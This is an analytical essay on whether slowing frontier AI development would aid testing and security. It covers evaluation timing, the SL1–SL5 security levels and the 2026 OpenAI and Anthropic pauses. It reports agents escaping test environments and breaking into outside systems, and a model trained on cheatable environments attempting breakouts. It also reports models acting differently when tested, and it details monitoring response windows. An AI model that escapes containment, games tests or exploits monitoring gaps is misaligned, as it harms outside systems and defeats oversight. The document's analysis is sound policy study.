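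Even a long slowdown might not give outside testers their three weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that labs "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such a law or a binding contract, a lab could slow down for a year and still give outsiders only four days to test at the end.

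How much extra days would add depends on what testers are looking for. Suppose, as a simplification, that one team finds a particular flaw at a constant rate of λ per day. If k equally good teams search independently, their chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−kλt)

If λ is 0.1 per day, an invented rate, one team has a 39 percent chance of finding the flaw after five days and an 86 percent chance after 20. Four teams reach 86 percent in five days, so here paying for more teams can replace calendar time. Each extra day also adds less than the one before, with a single team gaining 5.8 percentage points on the sixth day and 1.3 on the twenty-first. Real teams try many of the same things, so four of them would probably do somewhat worse than the formula implies. If the tests can't reveal the flaw at all, λ is zero and neither more teams nor more days will help.

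Testers can often show that a model may be dangerous faster than they can show that it is safe. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. OpenAI later explained that one way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A few successes can make that ability plausible, but to show that a model lacks it, testers must search through many ways it might have succeeded.

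A lab that adds protections as soon as it can't rule out a danger needs less testing time than one that waits for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### A slow method: the biology trial

It is hard to learn from written questions whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, because a model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who still can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly with a randomised trial.

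Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The AI models ran without the filters that would normally block dangerous questions.

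The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did better on growing cells, at 68.8 against 55.3 percent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

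The trial couldn't narrow that range much because so few people finished. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rate they actually saw without AI, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 315 people per group, or 630 in all, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions (with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level).

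That is about four times the number who took part. With enough laboratory space and staff, researchers could run a trial of that size in the same eight weeks. But they could not shorten it to two weeks by spending more, because participants have to learn from failed attempts and keep cells alive through several rounds of growth. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to run even longer so that more people have time to finish.

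The models did not stay current for that long. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the final session. Two of the three companies had thus released successors to the trial's main models before it ended. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the final session. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

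The trial took 34 weeks from the first session to the paper, and only eight of those weeks were laboratory work. More analysts might shorten the other 26 considerably. But even if the results had been ready when the laboratory work ended, they would mostly have described models that were no longer the newest.

The gap matters because models kept improving on written tests. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four sets of questions. The 2025 trial is a good reason not to infer from such scores that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, but it doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 Sol would help.

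If a lab held back a finished model for four or five months, researchers could run a trial on the model that people were about to receive. The lab could keep training its successor, but it would have to let scores of participants use an unreleased and partly unprotected model, which creates a security risk. The lab could instead add safeguards without waiting to learn whether they were necessary, as companies did in 2025. The trial would be most valuable when those safeguards are burdensome or when nobody is sure they work.

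### Problems that more weeks would leave

Repeating today's tests for longer would do little to overcome their limits. Once a model beats every human expert on a set of questions, the experts' scores no longer help testers judge what a further gain means. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so repeating a test may produce the same misleading result.

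Another limit is that test results may not hold in ordinary use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that findings hold outside the specific settings of a test. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic said that a model may refuse a dangerous request posed as a single question, then answer it after a user has gradually changed the subject over a long conversation. A lab will not find this weakness by spending another month testing single questions.

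Some of the remedies mainly require money. Developers already know how to test longer conversations, and they can pay for more of these tests, larger trials and more outside testers. Containing a powerful model during a test also takes engineering work, as labs learned in 2026 when test runs reached real systems.

Researchers need better methods to predict how AI will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Giving a model tools adds sources of variation, and having several such systems work together adds more. She called the result "a mess." A slowdown could give researchers time to catch up, but they might not find a usable method in a few extra months.

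Existing tests still have value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they aren't doing it to pursue some long-term goal beyond the task. Researchers gathered this evidence with imperfect tools, and it matters to anyone worried about loss of control.

The best use of a short extension may therefore be a different test whose result could change what the lab does. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends in a paper summarised by the UK AI Security Institute that evaluators first establish whether a result matters to a decision, and it treats time, computing power, access and expertise as limited resources. An extra week of testing would reduce risk very little if the lab would apply the same safeguards whatever the result.

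### How much of this labs already do

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already test their models in-house for dangerous abilities and try to break their own safeguards, so a delay would add less there. Their written commitments need much more work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

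Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

This makes it possible to distinguish between what a typical company could copy and what no company has yet promised. The last two columns below are subtractions from the published scores.

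| Area | Median | Best commitments combined | Could copy from others | Beyond any company's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |

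In governance, most of what the median company lacks already exists in another company's policy. The median company could appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without new research, and although recruitment takes some months, model training can continue in the meantime. In risk analysis, earning most of the missing points would require more than any company has committed to. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary practices may still be in development, so extra time could be worth more for risk analysis than for governance.

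These scores measure written commitments, and a lab may do more or less than it has committed to. Companies have also changed their practices since 2025. A score of 17 percent for risk analysis therefore doesn't mean companies do only a sixth of the testing they should.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. It defines four levels of assurance, and at each higher level auditors see more and take less on trust. The first level is the best of current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

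Moving from the first level to the second depends largely on a lab's consent and enough competent auditors. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to get the employee-like access it had promised. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products, a conflict of interest that extra time would not remove. Auditors can't yet reach the third and fourth levels, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research and labs to run early trials. Those trials would take time, so a slowdown could let auditors reach the higher levels before more dangerous models arrive.

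Slower change would also keep audits accurate for longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep altering their models and the software around them. Suppose an audit takes four weeks and auditors start again after each important change. If changes come every six weeks, the findings describe the current system for two of those six weeks, or a third of the time. If changes come every 12 weeks, they describe it for two-thirds of the time. To get this benefit, the company would have to slow changes to the product in use, not just delay its next large model.

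### Testing alongside development

If labs can test continually while they build, they may not need to slow down. They already do some of this testing. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack its containment system continuously.

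Evaluators can do much of their preparation while a model is still in training. They can write questions, recruit experts, negotiate access and practise on older models. The lab can also run automated tests on each checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and may find problems while they are still relatively easy to fix. A lab that started this work only after training ended would waste time it already had.

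But results from an early version may not apply to the final one. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests that previous models had refused when tested in the same way. Relying on tests of an older model, or only on tests of the first version, would have led to wrong conclusions about the model that followed. Some testing has to wait for a nearly final version, and some has to be repeated after a substantial change.

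Waiting to test a model until just before public release can also be too late, because employees may already be using it for research or to write code. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had introduced an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use. By November 2026, the company required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these new requirements slow the pace of releases, so testing alongside development has itself become a modest form of slowdown at the company.

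*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory wait before labs use new models internally. A lab would register each checkpoint with an auditor and could then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period. This period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that emerge in large groups of agents or over long tasks, are hard to bring out quickly. The lab could continue training during the wait, partly because blocking training would give labs a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

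How much testing would slow AI development depends on how labs use their own models. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days and tests each one for 30 days. If its researchers don't need the new model to build the next one, they can keep working during the test. The lab still finishes a model every 90 days, but each reaches users 30 days later. If the researchers do need the new model's help, work on its successor has to wait, and the interval between models could grow to as much as 120 days. With a 90-day test, the interval could double to 180 days.

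## What extra time adds to security

Holding back a finished model for three more weeks of testing also gives thieves three more weeks to steal it. A slowdown can still help security, because some protections take years to build and a lab may need them before it trains its next model. Other protections take only weeks, and a lab that lacks them probably hasn't made them a priority.

### What labs protect, and from whom

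AI data centres hold model weights, algorithms and training data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists skilled state hackers and insiders among the possible attackers.

Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the reported cost of training GPT-4 as $78 million and the cost of running such a model as less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief could also run the model without the filters and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers.

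A lab's algorithms, meaning its methods for building better models, are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a lab's methods could save a lot of computing power.

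Labs also have to protect the internal systems they use to train and run models. An attacker may want to sabotage a model instead of stealing it, for example by slipping harmful material into its training data. The attacker could also be the lab's own model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a distinct type of insider threat. The standard's first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although many defences against spies would also help.

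### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that specialists now use to discuss security at frontier labs. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

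| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
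| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers of defence |

A system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but at SL5, the highest level, someone could only "plausibly" claim that the system does. Thiergart and colleagues compare an attack at that level to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

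The hardware limit in SL4 shows how a lab can make theft difficult even for someone who has already broken in. Frontier weights can take up terabytes of storage. Suppose a set of weights takes up 2 terabytes and the lab's hardware lets only 1 megabit per second leave the building. Copying the weights would then take

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days, which gives the lab a good chance to notice. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of ordinary output per second. This is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with many millions of users, which helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about the costs and benefits of such limits.

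### How far away the top level is

RAND judged in 2024 that labs could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made this a priority. These included keeping all copies of the model weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring skilled outsiders to attack the defences. RAND considered protection against the most capable states, which it calls SL5, impossible at the time and thought it might take five years.

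Part of that judgement has since changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and RAND thinks operators can build them now with proven technology. But the design doesn't show that a whole lab could operate at SL5, because researchers who train and study models have to work with the weights in many more ways.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that produced the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is working on the wider problem. It wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The target date is no earlier than it was when the group began. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the goal as within three years, and preferably sooner (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

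Labs seem to be well short of this level. In 2024 RAND found that they had not fully carried out even its urgent recommendations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. An undated summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3, though this is an outside estimate rather than an audit. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, for their help, which shows that the labs are interested in SL5 but not that they meet it.

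Official standards are at an early stage too. The programme for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on SL3 and SL5 (NIST, 2026). By early August, the agency had published a first draft of security recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### Weeks, months and years

Security measures differ greatly in how long they take and what delays them. RAND's one-year and five-year figures apply to groups of measures, so the lead times below are rough estimates.

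| Measure | Lead time | Main limit | What a delay adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unnecessary access; writing a response plan | Weeks | Management priority | Almost nothing |
| Centralising weights; hardening the software that reaches them | Months | Engineers and money | Something, if a dangerous model is due within months |
| Setting up an insider-threat programme | Months to a year | Management priority and specialist staff | A little |
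| Vetting staff to government standards | A year or more | Legal powers and government help | Little without that help |
| Building shielded, isolated facilities | Years | Design and construction | A lot, if work has begun |
| Developing chips that protect weights during use | Years | Chip makers' design cycles | A lot, if chip makers are working on it |
| Detecting poisoned training data reliably | Unknown | An unsolved research problem | Uncertain |

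A manager can take away an employee's access to the weights in an afternoon, but the decision is difficult because the employee may have been using it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that labs cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. More time would not resolve that disagreement. A lab could make the cut less inconvenient by building software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, but this would take its engineers months.

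SL5 facilities are a much larger undertaking. They need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding to keep electronic signals from escaping, and double-doored entrances that prevent anyone from following an employee inside. Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs cannot add these capabilities on short notice. Yet IAPS reports that companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate. A lab that delays training but keeps building ordinary data centres will gain little physical security from the delay.

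Chips take years because a lab usually depends on another company's designs. In 2024, confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is using it, had strong industry support, and RAND expected it to be feasible soon. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, some protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs do not guard against physical attacks. A lab could avoid waiting for new chips by running only small programs that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination, but this might complicate its engineering.

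Vetting is different because a company lacks some of a government's powers to investigate people. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. An extra year would help a company interview more applicants, but only a political decision could give it access to government information about them.

The Task Force requires labs to screen all outside data for poisoning, but admits that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. Four people rated research on this problem for O'Brien and colleagues, and gave it 4.00 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. As with other unsolved problems, a delay helps only if researchers use it to find a method that works against such attackers.

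### Having protection ready before the model

A protection with a long lead time is most useful if it is in place before the model that needs it. Suppose a lab will start work on the protection in s months, the work will take L months, and the lab will finish training the model in T months. If the lab delays training by D months, the model will be without adequate protection for

max(0, s + L − T − D) months.

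If a secure facility takes 36 months to complete, work starts today, and a model is due in 24 months, the model will be exposed for 12 months. Each month the model is delayed removes one month of exposure, up to 12 months.Delaying it longer gains no further security from this facility. If the chance of theft is 2 percent per month while the model is exposed (an invented figure) and zero afterwards, the total risk is 21.5 percent without a delay and 11.4 percent with a six-month delay.

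This benefit requires the lab to postpone training, because postponing only the release would leave the risk at 21.5 percent. The lab also has to keep building the facility during the delay. If managers respond to the later training date by starting work on the facility 12 months later, even a 12-month delay achieves nothing.

We can roughly do this calculation for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 is mainly useful for protecting a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If labs can reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, the gap between having automated researchers and reaching SL5 could be anywhere from zero to nearly two years. Both dates are goals, and either could slip.

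The Task Force wants labs to prepare well enough to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A six-month slowdown could give a prepared lab enough time to complete the switch before training a dangerous model. A lab without the buildings, chips or vetted staff would still lack most of them after six months.

### Buying security without slowing down

Labs can do most of this while they keep training models. They can hire security engineers and outside attackers today, and RAND advises organisations that need a high level of security within a few years to start the slowest measures alongside the basic ones. In the example above, starting the facility 12 months earlier would have worked as well as delaying the model by 12 months, without making any product late.

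This is a strong objection to slowing down for the sake of basic security. It is weaker for a lab that has already started late, since money can't make up for the lost year. The security staff may also need more time than anyone expected, because attackers improve as well. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. If criminals gain abilities that only states used to have, a lab that was safe from them last year may no longer be. Slower progress in AI would delay that change and keep existing defences effective for longer.

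Competition can also keep labs from adopting security measures they could afford. According to RAND, SL4 requires many more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, so a lab that adopts it alone may fall behind rivals that don't. An agreement among labs to slow down could remove some of this pressure, but requiring all of them to reach SL4 before training models above a certain capability would address the problem more directly and delay only the labs that weren't ready.

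### Security under different views of AI risk

People who fear that AI systems will escape human control have a reason to want security even if they worry little about theft, because the isolation that protects a model from spies can also help contain it. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the SL5 standard's first author, describes containing such risks as a way to gain time for alignment research. Security also makes a slowdown more practical for a lab that is ahead, because the lab can't use its lead for safety work if a rival steals its model.

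Someone who thinks current models are fairly harmless has less reason to protect them, but may still value basic security because it takes little effort and keeps trade secrets safe. Strict security is harder to justify on this view. RAND describes a lively debate about how far labs need to secure different models, if at all.

Someone worried about concentrated power could even consider SL5 harmful, because it would leave the most capable models in the hands of a few vetted people, and labs might need help from national security agencies to achieve it. SL5's requirement that two people approve critical operations would reassure them, though, because it limits what any one employee or executive can do with a model.

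Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the biggest challenge to the value of security. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. If anyone can download a similarly capable model four months after a theft, years of security work may protect only a short lead. RAND accepts the principle of this objection. It sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once the developer has published the weights, and it advises labs to consider whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere.

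Four months can still matter, for example if software companies use the time to fix flaws that the new model can find. The lead may also be longer than four months, because labs have their models before the public does. If an open-weight model had matched Anthropic's Mythos four months after Mythos was released, a thief who stole Mythos's weights at the start of the four-month wait before release would have had a lead of about eight months. Models that labs use only for their own research could stay ahead even longer, and the SL5 standard is chiefly meant to protect these models.

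Open-weight models also don't prevent sabotage or stop a lab's own system from copying itself. Someone who considers theft unimportant may therefore still want a lab to protect its training data and contain its models. The labs had reason to do this in 2026, when their own agents broke into outside systems. Containment is a more reliable use of extra time than secrecy because its value depends less on whether theft matters.

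But given this lag, a slowdown by closed labs alone could erase their lead. If they stopped for six months while open-weight developers continued at their usual pace, the open models would catch up after about four months. The closed labs would have spent the delay building defences around models that no longer had a lead to protect. Open-weight developers might also slow down if they rely on closed models, for instance by training on their answers, but that is too uncertain to rely on. A slowdown protects a capability lead much better if open-weight developers take part.

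### The cost to safety research

Strict security can obstruct some of the research that people want a slowdown for. Interpretability researchers often need direct access to a model's weights. Under the SL5 draft, they would work in weight enclaves, isolated areas where every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher could not run a program, look at the result and immediately change the code.

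Suppose these rules halve the speed of interpretability research. A lab with 12 months before its next model would then get only six months' worth of research done. A six-month slowdown would raise that to nine months' worth, which is still less than the 12 months' worth the lab would have done under looser security with no slowdown.

Training happens in the enclaves too, so the rules would slow work on new capabilities as well. But the draft allows AI systems to run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser. If much of the work on new capabilities consists of these experiments, and interpretability research needs the weights, strict security could slow safety research more than capabilities research. This would not apply to all safety research, since some of it can run outside the enclaves.

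Researchers can reduce the burden of working in a secure enclave by developing their methods on small or open-weight models and taking only finished programs inside. This works less well when the behaviour they want to study appears only in the most capable models. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees also makes security harder, because the lab has to trust more people. RAND thinks well-designed interfaces can ease much of the conflict between access and security, and labs could use part of a slowdown to build and test them.

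Protecting algorithms would disrupt research even more. Because ideas can leak through conversations and documents, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection to restrict researchers' travel and communication and to divide researchers into groups that each know only part of the work. A safety researcher in one group might never hear about a problem another group found.

### Basic security and defence against states

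The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include and differed over the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about the nature of the problem. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Measures that would make staff less productive were the most controversial. Similarly, three of the ten topics that most divided O'Brien and colleagues' respondents were in hardware and infrastructure security.

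Both extreme positions imply that slowing down to build SL5 defences would do little to prevent theft. If SL3 already stops everyone, spending years on SL5 adds no protection, and if nothing stops a determined state, it adds very little. Delaying a model so that a lab can finish its SL5 defences makes sense only if those defences would make a likely theft unlikely. The SL5 Task Force and the labs that help it are working on that assumption, but the 2023 survey did not ask whether intelligence-grade security was achievable.

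Basic security is worth having whatever foreign governments do, because it protects against criminals and careless or disgruntled employees, whom any lab will face. A lab that makes it a priority can have most of it within about a year, so it is a poor argument for a long slowdown. Defence against states could gain much more from extra time, but it costs more, and experts still disagree about whether it would work.

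## The 2026 pauses and the dispute over slowing down

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work because they no longer trusted the protections around it. The surveys cover what experts think labs should do, and these pauses add evidence of what labs do when they give themselves more time. During the pauses, most of the effort went into containing and monitoring models and repairing faulty training tasks. The companies could stop for a few weeks without anyone's agreement. A longer slowdown is far more contentious, and people who agree about testing and security disagree about whether it would be worthwhile.

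### What the labs stopped

The summer pauses followed containment failures. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

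Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Developers call each task, together with its software and scoring rules, an environment. The fullest accounts of the pauses are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table combines information from both with the companies' later announcements.

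| When in 2026 | Lab | Reason | What stopped | What the lab did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, for about a month | Anthropic | Faulty environments were outpacing review | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Rebuilt the system for making and checking them |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Exposure was growing faster than defences | Most new product features | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
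| From July | OpenAI | Its agents' break-ins | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Restored them one by one under stricter controls |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | The break-ins, and signs that its Astra model might be critically capable at cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, extended monitoring |
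| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Checked behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Its own incidents | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and riskier environments | Built automatic blocking, improved isolation |
| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | No specific incident | The start of its next large training run | Security of the weights, alignment |

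The pauses were narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. Anthropic had resumed its cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August.

Anthropic moved the product engineers in early April, almost four months before it disclosed the incidents. Its security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company was using too many autonomous agents for its existing controls. Some researchers also temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

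### How the labs used the time

OpenAI tightened the isolation of programs written by its models and disconnected more of its research systems from the internet. It also extended monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity for each token (a small piece of text) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

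OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the activity. A harmful run could therefore continue for an hour after the system flags it, which is quick for a human investigation but long enough for agents to do a lot.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. If a lab's computing power is fixed, only 1/1.2 of it, or about 83 percent, remains for the work. The monitoring still uses this computing power after a pause ends, so better monitoring slightly slows research for as long as the lab keeps it.

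Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, which was configuring each test environment correctly. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers must now verify that the test environment is sealed. They must also state in every prompt what the model may and may not touch.

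Some of the work was alignment research. Anthropic suspected that environments in which a model can earn a high score by cheating contribute to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems to finish its task. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is useful evidence that repairing environments is alignment work, though the company ran the experiment on its own models in its own simulations.

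Much of this corresponds to practices that the 2023 respondents endorsed, such as monitoring deployed systems and containing dangerous models. But the pauses also interrupted a practice at the top of their list when Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations because they had become dangerous. Testers deliberately use models with reduced safeguards and run the tests thousands of times, so even a rare escape is likely to happen eventually. Extra time therefore won't help with some testing until security work has made it safe.

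A broad stop also interrupts safety research. OpenAI's new rules covered alignment experiments that executed code, and the company moved those experiments to secure environments first so they could restart. On 18 August, it still had a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs to move.

### Whether the labs lacked time

OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards its products had at the time would probably have prevented the July break-ins. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the research runs that needed them. Anthropic likewise used an existing method when it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In both cases, applying these methods earlier might have achieved much of what the pause did.

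Pausing an unsafe run limits the danger while engineers repair it, much as delaying training shortens the time a model spends without adequate security. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't speed up the repair, but this is no reason to stop a run that is already safe.

Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence that time was scarce, because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A hypothetical lab that makes 100 environments a week and can review 80 would have 200 unreviewed environments after ten weeks. If it stopped making new ones, its reviewers would clear the backlog in two and a half weeks, but the backlog would return to 200 ten weeks after production resumed at the old rates.

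To keep the gain, the imaginary lab has to review faster or produce less. Anthropic used its freeze to introduce a common specification and a new review system, and it required every repaired environment to pass again before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Under the new process, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In the imaginary lab, limiting production to 80 environments a week from the start would have prevented the backlog, which is an argument for a steadily slower pace over an occasional halt.

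It is harder to say how much the pauses improved the models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the very difficult hacking tasks it was given. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of comparable tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so a two-week pause cannot explain all of it.

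### Limits of the evidence

Most of these pauses followed security failures or warnings about them, so the labs unsurprisingly spent them on security. A lab that slowed down mainly to understand its models better might use the time differently.

Anthropic's latest delay is the closest to such a case. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no safety or security incident triggered it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. But six weeks is a short time for alignment research, and the company had not published results when he announced the delay. None of the pauses can show what a lab would achieve in its tenth or twentieth month of slowing down.

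The labs are also the main sources on their own conduct. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. But Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes the company did postpone something.

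Independent evaluators like those now working with Anthropic could check such claims, but Zvi thinks labs have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can see the training schedule could verify that a run started late. To judge whether the lab used the delay well, the evaluator would also need access to the work it did.

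### What supporters want the time for

On 28 July 2026, between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's, employees of leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They were concerned that labs might be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories and says that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

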